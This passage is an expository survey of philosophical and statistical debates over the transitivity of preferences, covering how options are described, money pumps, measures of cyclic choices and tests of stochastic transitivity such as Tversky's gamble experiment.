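| B | 70 m² | skyline, lake and woods | 60 minutes |
| C | 100 m² | brick wall | 30 minutes |

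Thoma prefers B to A for its size and view, C to B for its size and commute, and A to C for its view and commute. Apartment A has the same size, view and commute whichever apartment she compares it with, whereas cowardice in Maurice's case depends on the alternative. Only how A compares changes, such as whether it has the better view of the two. Someone could count that as a property and split the apartments, but every cycle involves a comparison of some kind, so this would allow every split. A defender of transitivity who refuses to count such comparisons as properties has to say that Thoma's preferences are irrational.

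Mamou would leave the choice of description to a separate theory of representation, outside decision theory. Leonard Savage, who wrote one of decision theory's founding works in 1954, required a description to leave out nothing relevant. Describing a textbook bet on the colour of a ball only by sums of money therefore assumes that the person doesn't care about the colour for its own sake. Similarly, Maurice may describe home as one option or as two, but not both at once. His preferences are irrational if it is one but not if it is two. On this view, Broome's argument fails at its last step, because a Humean view of preferences has no implications for how to describe the options.

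Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between programmes against a disease that was expected to kill 600. People usually preferred saving 200 for certain to a one-third chance of saving everyone. But when the certain result was described as 400 people dying, they usually preferred a one-third chance that nobody would die. Mamou points out that these answers are inconsistent only if being saved and not dying are the same thing to the person answering.

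Filipović replies that a separate theory of relevance would have the same problem. If people can decide for themselves what is relevant, Herb can say that the pairing is relevant to him. If the theory can override what people say, it depends on the kind of judgement that Broome said was unavoidable.

But Herb is less of a problem for these views than Filipović suggests. Hume allowed that a preference can be unreasonable when it comes with a false belief. Herb wants a high return, and Fiat's return doesn't depend on which other share the broker mentions. If he thinks it does, a Humean can correct him without judging what he wants. In another version of the example, Herb expects Fiat to do worse than Volkswagen because Italy was subordinate to Germany in the Second World War. A Humean can criticize that as a bad forecast. The problem comes back if Herb knows all this and hates the pairing anyway.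 He then has an aim besides high returns, and anyone who lets a person's own concerns determine the description has to accept that aim.

Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory may seem to make the description unimportant, because it gives consistent answers at every level of detail. In his theory, the value of an option is the average value of its finer versions, weighted by their probabilities. For Maurice,

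V(home) = V(home-in-peace) × P(in peace | home) + V(home-as-a-coward) × P(as a coward | home).

Suppose Maurice values home-in-peace at $100, Rome at $60, mountaineering at $30 and home-as-a-coward at nothing. If the two versions of home are equally likely, home is worth $50, and he should rank Rome first, home second and mountaineering third. But Maurice knows the alternative when he chooses, so home is worth $100 to him against Rome and nothing against mountaineering. An advocate of Jeffrey's theory could insist that an offer of home means only home, whatever else it involves. Mamou answers that this would be a requirement on how Maurice understands words, not on his rationality.

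### The last apple

In 1993 the economist Amartya Sen denied that choices can be consistent or inconsistent in themselves. In his best-known example, a dinner guest who can take the last apple in the bowl or have nothing chooses nothing, because taking the last apple would be rude. If the bowl had held another apple, she would have taken the one she left. An observer who saw only what she took in each case would conclude that she prefers having nothing to having the apple, and also the reverse.

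Both choices make sense if she wants fruit but also wants to be polite, but one of them would be a mistake if she only wanted fruit. Sen argued that we therefore can't judge any consistency condition on choices without referring to something outside the choices themselves, such as the chooser's aims or values.

Another of his examples, which Mamou retells, produces a cycle from pairwise choices alone. A friend offers you two pieces of fruit and keeps the one you leave. You take a big apple over an orange, and an orange over a small apple. But when offered both apples, you politely take the small one. The cycle disappears if we count taking the big apple and leaving your friend a small one as a different option from taking the big apple and leaving an orange.

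This reply preserves transitivity, but Sen's point still holds, because only someone who knows that you care about manners has a reason to split the big apple into separate options and not the orange. However, Sen's argument doesn't determine which aims are acceptable. An observer who learns that Herb sincerely hates certain pairings has the external information that Sen asked for, but still has to decide whether it justifies splitting the options.

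### Anand's charge and Heim's reply

Anand denies that rationality requires transitive preferences, and Heim (2013), in *Getting the Description Right*, discusses his complaint that relabelling options to rescue transitivity is arbitrary. A rule like Broome's would make the labels less arbitrary, but it requires judging what is worth caring about, for example by accepting cowardice as a reason to distinguish options and rejecting a hatred of pairings. Broome thinks such judgements are unavoidable.

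Heim replies that Anand relies on two questionable assumptions, one of which is that observed choice is the only evidence of what someone prefers. Jane, who switched to the cheesecake when she heard about the lemon pie, may have known that this was her last chance to have the cheesecake. An investigator could ask her, or find out whether the teahouse drops its oldest cake. Heim proposes that a label should match the person's reasons for choosing. An observer may revise it afterwards, as long as the evidence for the revision doesn't come from the observer.

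The other assumption is that describing how people choose is a separate project from judging whether they choose rationally. Heim thinks this separation is too sharp. Critics of transitivity cite experiments in which people violate it, and these would be irrelevant if behaviour had no bearing on what counts as rational. Judging whether Jane chose well also requires an accurate account of what she thought she was choosing.

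Heim's reply answers the complaint that observers can pick whichever label suits them, since an investigator may be able to tell if Jane made up the story about the last cheesecake after ordering. But we still have to judge what is worth caring about, because a sincere reason can be a strange one. Heim would call Jane irrational if the last-chance story was false and she switched only because she enjoys violating axioms. In that case, though, her enjoyment was the ground on which she decided. To leave it out of the label, Heim, like Broome, needs a view about which grounds are good.

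### Can a money pump settle the matter?

A money pump may seem to avoid this problem, since almost everyone agrees that paying for nothing is bad. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, describes a dean in 1955 with three contracts to offer: a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 and an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate would give up $500 in salary to move up one rank, but he prefers the assistant professorship to the full one because it pays $1,000 more. He starts with the full professorship and pays $20 to switch to the assistant professorship, $20 more for the associate one, and another $20 to get the full professorship back. Like the diner with her pasta, he ends up with what he had at the start, but $60 poorer.

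This won't work on a candidate who knows about all three offers in advance. He knows he would accept the last switch, so if he accepted the second, he would end up with the full professorship and be $60 poorer. He would rather have the assistant professorship and be $20 poorer, so he makes the first switch and stops. Gustafsson agrees that a convincing pump must work on people who know the whole plan, and argues that other sequences of offers do.

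Larry Temkin, a philosopher who thinks "better than" may not be transitive, denies that people with cyclic preferences have to accept such trades. He argues that only someone who considers each choice in isolation would accept them, and that this is a bad way to make decisions because such a person would never give up smoking. Toby Handfield, in *Rational choice and the transitivity of betterness*, agrees but doubts that considering the whole sequence is enough. In his version of an example from Temkin, a series of small steps leads from a month of excruciating torture to many years with a mosquito bite. If every outcome in the series is worse than some other, a rule of picking an outcome that no other beats gives no guidance, not even a reason to avoid the torture. Handfield finds this absurd and suggests that some of the outcomes may not be comparable.

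Both sides in these disputes assume that we already know when two outcomes are the same. Gustafsson defines a final outcome as a description of the world that includes everything the agent cares about, so the candidate ends where he began only if he doesn't care how he came to have the contract or which others he turned down. Maurice does care what he turned down, so choosing the same option over a different alternative gives him a different outcome.

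Suppose Maurice has a mountaineering trip booked, and a travel agent charges $10 for each change of plan. He still values home-in-peace at $100, Rome at $60, mountaineering at $30 and home-as-a-coward at nothing.

| Event | Change in value | Fee | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| He swaps mountaineering for Rome | +$30 | $10 | +$20 |
| He swaps Rome for home | +$40 | $10 | +$30 |
| The agent offers mountaineering again | −$100 | none | −$100 |
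| He swaps home for mountaineering | +$30 | $10 | +$20 |
| Total | $0 | $30 | −$30 |

Maurice ends up with the mountaineering trip he started with and $30 less, although his refined preferences are transitive. Every swap was worth more to him than it cost. He lost money because the agent's offer turned home-in-peace into home-as-a-coward before he had agreed to anything. Broome compared this to stealing Maurice's shirt and selling it back to him, and said that rationality can't protect anyone from such treatment. Filipović disagrees, because the agent knows nothing that Maurice doesn't, and because protection from this kind of trading was supposed to be the benefit of transitive preferences.

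If Maurice knows about all three offers in advance, he can protect himself by refusing the second swap. Stopping at Rome leaves him with a trip worth $60 for a $10 fee, or $50 after the fee. If he went on, he would pay $30 in fees for a trip worth $30. He would also refuse the second swap if he thought staying at home was already cowardly because he had given up mountaineering.

He may instead gain from the trades. Suppose mountaineering is worth $65 to him when he chooses it over staying at home, because it then feels brave. He starts with a trip worth $30 and ends with one worth $65, so after paying $30 in fees he is $5 better off. A second round would cost him another $30 and return him to the same $65 trip, so this defence covers only the first round. But whether the first round exploited him depends on whether the two mountaineering trips are the same option, which is the question the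 money pump was supposed to settle.

In *The Problem of Reindividuation and Money-Pump Arguments*, Filipović (2023) presents this as a dilemma for Mamou's defence of Humeans, who must either accept Broome's conclusions or give up money pumps as a justification for the axioms. His later article extends the point to every finer description. Money pumps work by exchanging goods, so they support transitivity only for descriptions that treat the same good as the same option throughout. He also cites a review by Hal Arkes, Gerd Gigerenzer and Ralph Hertwig, which covered more than 100 studies of people who violated axioms of rationality and found no evidence that anyone had become a money pump. This casts doubt on how much the threat matters in practice, but it doesn't show that the trades would be rational.

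Filipović himself proposes describing options as goods that people can choose and exchange whatever the alternatives are. A stolen $100 and a gift of $100 are still different options, because how the money was obtained doesn't depend on what else is available. But staying home is the same option whatever Maurice could do instead, so his preferences form a cycle. Filipović thinks such a cycle can be rational when different considerations matter in different pairings, so he rejects transitivity as a universal requirement. Maurice could still make decisions, for example by taking the first acceptable option and stopping there.

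### Where the positions part

Nobody in this dispute thinks that choices alone determine how to describe them. Broome also needs a view of what it is rational to prefer, Dreier needs preferences that no choice could reveal, and Heim needs evidence of the person's reasons. Even Filipović, who describes the options as plain goods, has to decide to ignore what the person turned down. They all agree on whether a given set of choices forms a cycle once the descriptions of the options are fixed.

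The positions differ over who settles the labels, and the results differ most for a Herb who knows that the pairing has no effect on his returns and hates it anyway:

| Position | May Maurice split home? | May this Herb split Fiat? |
|---|---|---|
| Broome | Yes, if cowardice makes staying at home worse | No, unless the pairing makes owning Fiat worse |
| Pettit and Dreier | Yes, if he cares about cowardice | Yes, since he cares about the pairing |
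| Mamou | A separate theory must decide | A separate theory must decide |
| Filipović | No, and his cycle may be rational | No, so his cycle remains |

Pettit and Dreier respect what Herb wants, but their approach gives him the same defence it gives Maurice. Broome can treat Herb and Maurice differently only by judging their reasons. Filipović avoids judging reasons when he labels the options, but he then needs another way to explain why Maurice's cycle is acceptable and Herb's is not.

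## What can be tested once the options are fixed

If an observer commits to plain labels before the first diner chooses, her cycle of burrito, pasta and sushi shows that at least one of the observer's assumptions is wrong. It could be transitivity, but the observer also assumes that the labels are right, that the diner strictly preferred whatever she took, and that her preferences stayed the same from one menu to the next. The observer can keep transitivity and change the labels, but labels picked after seeing her choices have to be tested on new choices.

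In the simplest test, a person chooses once from every pair of options, with no ties or refusals allowed, and each choice counts as exact. *Extracting preference relations from data* points out that nobody can choose both x over y and y over x in this design. Since the choices are also complete, transitivity is the only condition they can violate.

### Counting the cycles

Ten dishes form 120 triples, which would be tedious to check one by one. Kendall and Babington Smith (1940), in *On the method of paired comparisons*, introduced a count of cyclic triples that requires only the number of times each option wins. The count works because a triple without a cycle has exactly one option that beats the other two, whereas a cyclic triple has none. An option with s wins beats both of the others in s(s − 1)/2 triples, one for each pair of options it beat. Adding these up over all n options gives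 the number of transitive triples, and the rest are cyclic:

cyclic triples = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ s(s − 1)/2.

Suppose a diner chooses from each pair of these five dishes: burrito, pasta, sushi, curry and dumplings. She takes the one listed earlier, except that she takes sushi over the burrito.

| Dish | Beats | Wins (s) | s(s − 1)/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| burrito | pasta, curry, dumplings | 3 | 3 |
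| pasta | sushi, curry, dumplings | 3 | 3 |
| sushi | burrito, curry, dumplings | 3 | 3 |
| curry | dumplings | 1 | 0 |
| dumplings | none | 0 | 0 |

Five dishes form ten triples, and nine of them are transitive. The remaining one is the familiar cycle of burrito, pasta and sushi.

If her one exception had been dumplings over the burrito, the wins would have been 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1. The sum would be 7, leaving three cyclic triples, although she would still have departed from the list only once. Reversing one choice in a ranking creates one cyclic triple for each option ranked between the two, so the count depends on how far apart they are. Slater (1961), in *Inconsistencies in a schedule of paired comparisons*, remarked that Kendall and Babington Smith gave only simplicity and convenience as reasons for counting triples. He counted the fewest choices that would have to be reversed to produce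 a ranking, which is one in both versions of the example. Both measures are zero exactly when the choices are transitive, so they differ only in how they measure the severity of a failure.

To compare people, researchers often convert the count into a *coefficient of consistency*, which is 1 minus the number of cyclic triples divided by the largest number possible. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) gives this maximum as n(n² − 1)/24 when n is odd and n(n² − 4)/24 when n is even. For five dishes it is 5, so the coefficient is 0.8 if the diner's exception is sushi over the burrito and 0.4 if it is dumplings over the burrito. Someone who tossed a coin for every pair would average 0.5, so a person who departed from a ranking once can score lower than a typical coin-tosser. The coin-tosser's average falls as the list gets longer, to 0.25 for ten dishes and towards zero for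 very long lists, so a coefficient is hard to interpret without the number of options.

### How much a result without cycles shows

Coin-tossing also provides a baseline for choices with no cycles at all. The earlier counts for three and ten dishes are instances of a general formula. With n options, n! of the 2^(n(n−1)/2) possible sets of choices are transitive, so random choices contain no cycle with probability

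n! / 2^(n(n−1)/2).

| Options | Pairs | Probability of no cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.375 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.12 |
| 6 | 15 | 0.022 |
| 7 | 21 | 0.0024 |
| 10 | 45 | 0.0000001 |

A cycle-free result is therefore weak evidence of a ranking with three options and strong evidence with ten.

Researchers who can offer only three options can compensate for this small number by testing many subjects. *Female mate choice in convict cichlids is transitive* compared the share of female fish whose preferences among three males were transitive to the 6 in 8 expected by chance. If twenty females chose at random, all twenty would have transitive preferences with probability 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%.

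At the other extreme, *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods* cites an experiment in which male fruit flies chose between females from ten inbred strains, and their choices put all ten strains in order. Such an order would be very unlikely by chance, but it comes from the pooled choices of many flies, so it doesn't show that any single fly had a ranking.

### Judging descriptions by what they predict

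An observer can work out a diner's ranking of ten dishes without seeing choices from all 45 pairs. She places each new dish in the ranking so far by having the diner choose between it and the middle dish, then between it and the middle dish of the half where it belongs, and so on. This takes at most 25 choices, none of which can produce a cycle. The ranking then predicts the diner's choices from the other 20 or more pairs. A diner who chose at random would match 20 predictions about once in a million tries.

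Labels that include the menu predict none of these choices, because a utility function over them can fit whichever option the person picks from each pair. *Recovering utility* (2023) measures this flexibility with the *VC dimension* (named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis), which is the largest number of choices that a class of utility functions can fit whatever the person's answers are.

For ten dishes under plain labels, the VC dimension is nine. If the observer offers the burrito against each of the other nine dishes, any set of answers fits a ranking that puts the dishes that beat the burrito above it and the rest below. But any ten different pairs must include a loop, such as burrito and pasta, pasta and sushi, sushi and burrito, and no ranking fits if each dish in the loop beats the next. If the labels include the menu, the VC dimension is 45, which is the number of possible pairs, so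 no set of answers could prove the observer wrong. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) treats a small VC dimension as a version of Occam's razor, with simplicity measured by how few arbitrary answers a set of hypotheses can fit.

Many useful descriptions lie between these two. Suppose a waiter shows the diner the two dishes in each of her ten choices one after the other. In the three choices that form her cycle, she took the dish he showed first. In the other seven, he showed the curry or the dumplings first and she took the other dish. An observer could propose that being shown first adds a fixed bonus to a dish's utility. Utilities of 8 for the burrito, pasta and sushi, 4 for the curry and 0 for the dumplings, with a bonus of 2, fit all ten choices. This description splits each of the five dishes into two options, shown first and shown second, but it needs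 only one more number than plain labels because the bonus is the same for every dish.

The new description also makes predictions about the same ten pairs in reverse order:

| Description | Numbers needed | Fit to the first ten choices | Prediction for the ten reversed menus |
|---|---|---|---|
| dish alone | 5 | nine at most | the same dish from each pair |
| dish, with a bonus for being shown first | 6 | all ten | seven choices stay the same, and at least two of the other three switch |
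| a separate answer for each menu | 20 | all ten | none |

With the utilities above, all three choices in the cycle switch. Other utilities also fit the first ten choices, but with any of them, at least two of the three choices must switch. If the diner's cycle has nothing to do with order, none of the three should switch.

The description also applies to new dishes. Suppose the waiter adds ramen, shows it before the curry, and she takes the curry. The curry then beats the ramen by more than the bonus. The burrito, pasta and sushi each beat the curry by more than the bonus, so she should take any of those three over the ramen in either order. She should also take the curry over the ramen when he shows the curry first, which makes seven predictions from one choice.

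These predictions are the real test, because removing the cycle was easy. Suppose one dish in each pair comes on a heavier plate. A bonus for heavier plates removes the cycle if the diner took the heavier plate in at least two of the cycle's three choices, and a penalty removes it otherwise. The same is true of any other feature that exactly one dish in each pair has, so an observer who looks for such a feature after seeing the choices will always find one. To tell whether order or weight matters, the observer has to show the diner new menus on which the heavier plate comes second.

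This partly answers Anand's complaint about labels chosen after the fact. An observer may base a label on the choices it is meant to explain, as long as other choices could still show it to be wrong. Order is a reasonable candidate, since it can influence people's choices even when nobody thinks it should, and it can also affect language models' answers. *Some problems in paired comparisons and goodness of fit for logistic regression* reviews a similar adjustment in statistical models of noisy choices.

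### Separating scores from cycles

Counting cycles treats a slight preference like a strong one. If the diner also reports how much more one dish is worth to her than another, an observer can ask how much of her preferences a utility function accounts for. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, developed a method for this called HodgeRank. It starts from a number Y(x, y) for each pair, which is positive if she prefers x, like the function φ for Fred's lunches. It then finds scores s that minimize

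Σ (s(x) − s(y) − Y(x, y))²,

where the sum runs over all the pairs she compared. The differences between scores are the part of her answers that a utility function can explain. What is left over is a cyclic remainder.

Suppose the diner values the burrito $6 more than the pasta, the pasta $5 more than the sushi, and the sushi $1 more than the burrito. When she has compared every pair, a dish's score is the sum of its measured advantages over the others, divided by the number of dishes. The burrito gets (6 − 1)/3 = 5/3, the pasta (−6 + 5)/3 = −1/3, and the sushi (−5 + 1)/3 = −4/3.

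| Comparison | Measured | Difference in scores | Cyclic remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| burrito over pasta | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| pasta over sushi | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| sushi over burrito | 1 | −3 | 4 |

If scores fully explained her answers, the measured numbers would add up to zero around the loop. They add up to 12, which Jiang and colleagues call the *curl*, and each comparison gets a third of it. The sum of squares is 14 for the part the scores explain and 48 for the cyclic remainder, which together equal the 62 for the measured numbers. The remainder is therefore 77% of the total, and the scores summarize her answers poorly. The same calculation gives 97% for Fred's cycle. Jiang and colleagues treat the size of the remainder as a "certificate of reliability" for the ranking. They don't assume that a large remainder comes from mistakes, since someone who judges by several criteria may have cyclic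 preferences, as Fred does.

Transitive choices can also leave a cyclic remainder. If a diner values the burrito $5 above pasta, pasta $4 above sushi, and the burrito only $6 above sushi, her choices are transitive, but the first two differences add up to $9 rather than $6. Spread over the three comparisons, the $3 gap gives a cyclic remainder of $1 each, or about 4% of the total sum of squares. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) likewise distinguishes a transitive order from consistent dollar amounts.

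HodgeRank is a poor test of transitivity when the observer knows only which dish the diner took. Pokharel and colleagues say the coefficient of consistency summarizes the size of the curl, and suggest that the curl is negligible when the coefficient is near 1. But if every win counts as 1 and every loss as −1, even a perfect ranking of ten dishes leaves a remainder of about 27%, because the top dish beats the second by as much as it beats the last.

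HodgeRank is more useful than counting triples when some pairs are missing. Suppose a diner has compared four dishes only in a ring, and prefers each dish to the next, and the last to the first, by $1. She hasn't compared all three pairs in any triple, so there are no cyclic triples to count. HodgeRank gives every dish a score of zero and classifies the whole pattern as cyclic. Jiang and colleagues call this kind of remainder *harmonic* and separate it from the part that comes from triples. They suggest that if nearly all the remainder comes from triples, the order of closely ranked options may be unreliable, but the order of widely separated ones can still be trusted.

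The remainder can also suggest a better description. In the example with $6, $5 and $1, the remainder is $4 for every comparison. If the waiter showed the burrito before the pasta, the pasta before the sushi, and the sushi before the burrito, a $4 bonus for being shown first would explain the remainder exactly. This fit is not evidence for the bonus, because it uses three numbers (two score gaps and the bonus) to match three measurements. But the description also predicts the amounts when each pair is shown in the opposite order. She should value the pasta $2 above the burrito, the sushi $3 above the pasta, and the burrito $7 above the sushi.

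### Forecasts, motives and reasons

The description that best forecasts a person's choices may not identify what she acts on. If a kitchen always serves burritos on red plates, pasta on blue and sushi on green, describing the choices by plate color forecasts them as well as describing them by dish. Serving a burrito on a blue plate would separate the two, but the observer has to think of this test and be able to run it. The observer's records may also omit the true reason. A diner who always takes the less salty dish may seem to choose by price if saltier dishes are cheaper and the observer has recorded prices but not salt content.

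Ford and colleagues similarly warn that a single utility function may reproduce all the dollar values that language models assign on a person's behalf and still misrepresent what the person wants.

A distinction that improves forecasts may still be unreasonable. Treating Herb's Fiat shares as a different option in each pairing would make his choices easier to predict, but Broome's rule could still forbid it. Similarly, a utility function with a bonus for being shown first may perfectly forecast the choices of the diner who favours whatever dish the waiter shows first. But if being shown first is no reason to prefer a dish, Broome would still count her preferences among the dishes as cyclic, and therefore irrational.

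## Transitivity when the same choice varies from one occasion to the next

If a person chooses once from each pair, an observer can check her choices for cycles. But a diner who returns every week may choose the burrito over the pasta on seven visits in ten and the pasta on the other three, so there is no single choice between them to check. Adding the date to every label would remove the conflict, but also nearly all the predictions. The observer can instead keep the plain labels and use *choice probabilities*, where P(A over B) is the share of occasions on which she chooses A when repeatedly offered A and B. Transitivity then has to be defined as a condition on these probabilities, and researchers disagree about which condition to use.

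People switch often enough for this to matter. Chen and Liu (2026), in *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error*, cite research by the economist John Hey, which found that risky choices were about 75–85% consistent on average. Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, gives data on 327 people who chose twice from each of ten pairs of gambles and switched 16% of the time on average. They switched 20–22% of the time for the pairs that were most alike and 7–17% for the others.

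Switching can produce cycles even if a person's ranking never changes. Suppose a diner ranks the burrito first, pasta second and sushi third, but takes the wrong dish with probability e in any choice. Two answers to the same question then differ with probability 2e(1 − e). A round of three choices forms a cycle if she errs only on burrito and sushi, or on both of the other pairs but not on that one. The probability of this is

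e(1 − e)² + e²(1 − e) = e(1 − e),

which is half the rate at which she switches. If she gives the same answer twice 80% of the time, about one round in ten will contain a cycle. A few cycles are therefore poor evidence that she has no ranking.

### Errors and changing rankings

On the *error reading*, the diner has one fixed ranking and sometimes departs from it by mistake. Birnbaum gives the example of people who lift a 100-gram coin and a 105-gram coin once each and judge which is heavier. They pick the lighter coin about 20% of the time, and nobody would attribute this to a change in their ranking of the coins.

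On the *sampling reading*, the diner has several rankings, follows different ones on different visits, and makes no mistakes. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses the same two readings to test language models.

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, illustrate the sampling reading with a student who meets his adviser three times a week. Each time, he offers her two of three meeting places. Two-thirds of the time, she takes the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre. The student suspects that her preferences are intransitive. In fact, she always picks the place closer to where she has been teaching:

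| Day | Her ranking |
|---|---|
| Monday | alumni centre, library, coffee shop |
| Wednesday | library, coffee shop, alumni centre |
| Friday | coffee shop, alumni centre, library |

She has a transitive ranking every day, and the cycle appears only when the student adds up the days.

The sampling reading in effect refines the options by the chooser's state on each occasion, splitting the alumni centre into the alumni centre on a Monday, on a Wednesday and on a Friday. The state is easy to observe here, but a diner's state might be a mood that nobody records.

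Unless the observer adds an assumption, labels that include unobserved states could fit any choices, just as labels that include the menu can. The usual assumption is that the menu doesn't affect how often each state occurs. Suppose the student violated this assumption by offering the alumni centre and library only on Mondays, the library and coffee shop only on Wednesdays, and the coffee shop and alumni centre only on Fridays. The adviser's choices would then form a cycle every week, even though the adviser always walked to the closer place. Experimenters try to avoid this by presenting the pairs in random order and mixing in unrelated choices.

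### Conditions on choice probabilities

Suppose a person takes A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects*, a study of how nematode worms choose between smells, gives three conditions that P(A over C) might then have to meet:

| Condition | P(A over C) must be at least | If the other two probabilities are 0.6 and 0.8 |
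|---|---|---|
| weak stochastic transitivity | one half | at least 0.5 |
| moderate stochastic transitivity | the smaller of the other two | at least 0.6 |
| strong stochastic transitivity | the larger of the other two | at least 0.8 |

Weak stochastic transitivity follows from the error reading if the person errs less than half the time on every pair. She then chooses the higher-ranked option more often than not, so her majority choices match her ranking. Strong stochastic transitivity also requires that errors become rarer as the gap in utility grows. If she ranks A above B and B above C, then A is at least as far above C as it is above B, so she should choose A over C at least as reliably as she chooses A over B. The Bradley–Terry model makes this assumption, since it sets the log-odds of a choice equal to the difference between the two options' scores.

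The sampling reading leads to a *random utility model*, in which each choice follows one transitive ranking, drawn at random from a fixed distribution over rankings. Three dishes can be ranked in six ways, and three of these rankings put the burrito above the pasta. P(burrito over pasta) is the total probability of those three rankings.

This model restricts the choice probabilities in a different way. Suppose a diner takes A over B 90% of the time and B over C 90% of the time. Rankings with B above A then have a total probability of 10%, and so do rankings with C above B. Every other ranking puts A above B and B above C, and therefore A above C. She must take A over C at least 80% of the time. The general rule is the *triangle inequality*:

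P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1.

The rule must also hold when A, B and C swap places. If the person always picks one option from each pair, the six versions for three options reduce to two, which together require

1 ≤ P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A) ≤ 2.

Five options form ten triples with two distinct triangle inequalities each, so there are 20 to check. For up to five options, these inequalities are also sufficient, so if they all hold, some distribution over rankings produces those choice probabilities. With six or more options, the probabilities can satisfy every triangle inequality even when no distribution over rankings produces them.

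Even when a random utility model fits, the choice probabilities may not determine which rankings the person uses. For example, if she chooses between three dishes two at a time and picks each dish in a pair half the time, she may be using all six possible rankings equally often, or switching at random between one ranking and its reverse.

### Where the two readings disagree

As *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* points out, weak stochastic transitivity does not imply the random utility model, and the random utility model does not imply weak stochastic transitivity. Two examples are enough to show this:

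| Example | P(A over B) | P(B over C) | P(A over C) | Weak stochastic transitivity | Triangle inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three rankings in rotation | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | fails, since 1/3 is below 1/2 | holds, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1 |
| One ranking with uneven errors | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | holds | fails, since 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.6 = 1.2 |

The adviser is an example of the rotation, with A as the alumni centre, B as the library and C as the coffee shop. Her three rankings are equally common, so her majority preferences between pairs form a cycle, just as they would for three voters who each held one of the rankings. The Marquis de Condorcet described this voting paradox in 1785.

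The probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6 could come from someone who always ranks A first, B second and C third, but who makes mistakes 10% of the time on each neighbouring pair and 40% of the time on A and C. These mistakes would be odd, since the options furthest apart in her ranking should be the easiest to distinguish. Weak stochastic transitivity allows them because it depends only on which option in each pair is chosen more often, so a 51% preference counts the same as a 100% one.

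Moderate stochastic transitivity rules out this example. If P(A over C) is at least as large as the smaller of the other two probabilities, the left side of the triangle inequality is at most the larger of those two, which can't exceed 1. For up to five options, choices that satisfy moderate or strong stochastic transitivity therefore also fit a random utility model. The converse is false, as the adviser's choices show.

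Data can fail either condition. If every combination of the three probabilities were equally likely, weak stochastic transitivity would rule out a quarter of them and the triangle inequalities would rule out a third.

### Tversky's gambles

Amos Tversky published the best-known experiment on intransitive choices in 1969. He used five gambles, each of which offered a chance of a prize and otherwise paid nothing. Regenwetter and colleagues later repeated the experiment with the prizes converted to 2007 dollars:

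| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize |
|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $28.00 |
| b | 8/24 | $26.60 |
| c | 9/24 | $25.20 |
| d | 10/24 | $23.80 |
| e | 11/24 | $22.40 |

Participants saw the chances of winning as shaded areas on a wheel. Tversky expected some of them to ignore small differences in chance and choose the larger prize, but to choose the better chance when the difference was large. He called this rule a *lexicographic semiorder*. Someone who ignores differences of up to 2/24 chooses a over b and b over d, but d over a.

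*Intransitivity and Transitivity of Preferences* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2020) describes how Tversky chose his participants. In a first session, 18 students chose three times from each of the four neighbouring pairs and from the extreme pair, a and e. Eight of them mostly took the larger prize from neighbouring pairs but the better chance from the extreme pair, and Tversky invited those eight back. They chose 20 times from each of the ten pairs over five weekly sessions, with other choices in between. At the end of each session, they played one of their chosen gambles for real money.

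Tversky concluded that five of the eight violated weak stochastic transitivity by more than chance could explain. Regenwetter and colleagues call the selection of participants cherry-picking, while Ranyard and colleagues defend it as a transparent part of the design. Tversky tested his prediction on new choices, so the selection doesn't undermine the result for any one participant. But because of the selection, "five of eight" is not an estimate of how common such violations are among students.

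Tversky's statistical test was a more serious problem. Majority cycles can come from chance alone. Someone who chooses among three gambles by tossing a coin, 20 times for each pair, will produce one about 14% of the time. A test has to allow for this, but the calculation is difficult because the usual formula for a likelihood-ratio test doesn't apply when the hypothesis consists of inequalities. In 1985, Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne corrected Tversky's calculation and found a significant violation for only one of the eight participants. Few later authors noticed, according to Regenwetter and colleagues, who counted at least 110 studies published after 1985 that still cited Tversky as having demonstrated violations of transitivity or of rational choice.

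### Testing random utility instead

Regenwetter and colleagues objected to weak stochastic transitivity itself, because the adviser violates it despite following a ranking every time. They tested Tversky's data against the triangle inequalities instead. Six of the eight participants broke at least one inequality, but only participant 3 did so significantly (p = 0.01), and participant 6 was borderline (p = 0.05).

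The number of inequalities a participant broke was a poor guide to the strength of the evidence against a random utility model. Participant 1 broke six of the 20, but by small enough margins that chance could explain them (p = 0.34). Participant 5 broke only one, but the evidence against the model was slightly stronger (p = 0.20).

For their own experiment, Regenwetter and colleagues recruited 18 students without a pretest. Each student chose 20 times from every pair in three sets of five gambles. One set was Tversky's, another had cash prizes with equal average payoffs, and the last had prizes such as coffees and movie rentals. The triangle inequalities failed significantly in two of the 54 sets of results. At the 5% level, chance alone could produce two or three such failures, so they concluded there was little evidence of intransitive preferences. However, both failures came from the same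 student, each with a p-value below 0.01, so they are harder to attribute to chance than two failures by different students would be.

A test that rarely rejects anything would be uninformative, so this one was also tried on 1,000 simulated cases in which the true probabilities violated the triangle inequalities. It rejected the random utility model in 76.6% of them. A reanalysis of 107 sets of results that pooled many people's choices found four significant violations. The pooled results are less relevant to individuals, because the different rankings in the model may belong to different people.

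Variable choices can still be transitive on this test. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* applied the triangle inequalities to choices by people with damage to the lower middle part of the frontal lobes, who chose 15 times from each possible pair of five items. Their choices were unstable but fitted a mixture of transitive rankings.

### The same frequencies from different people

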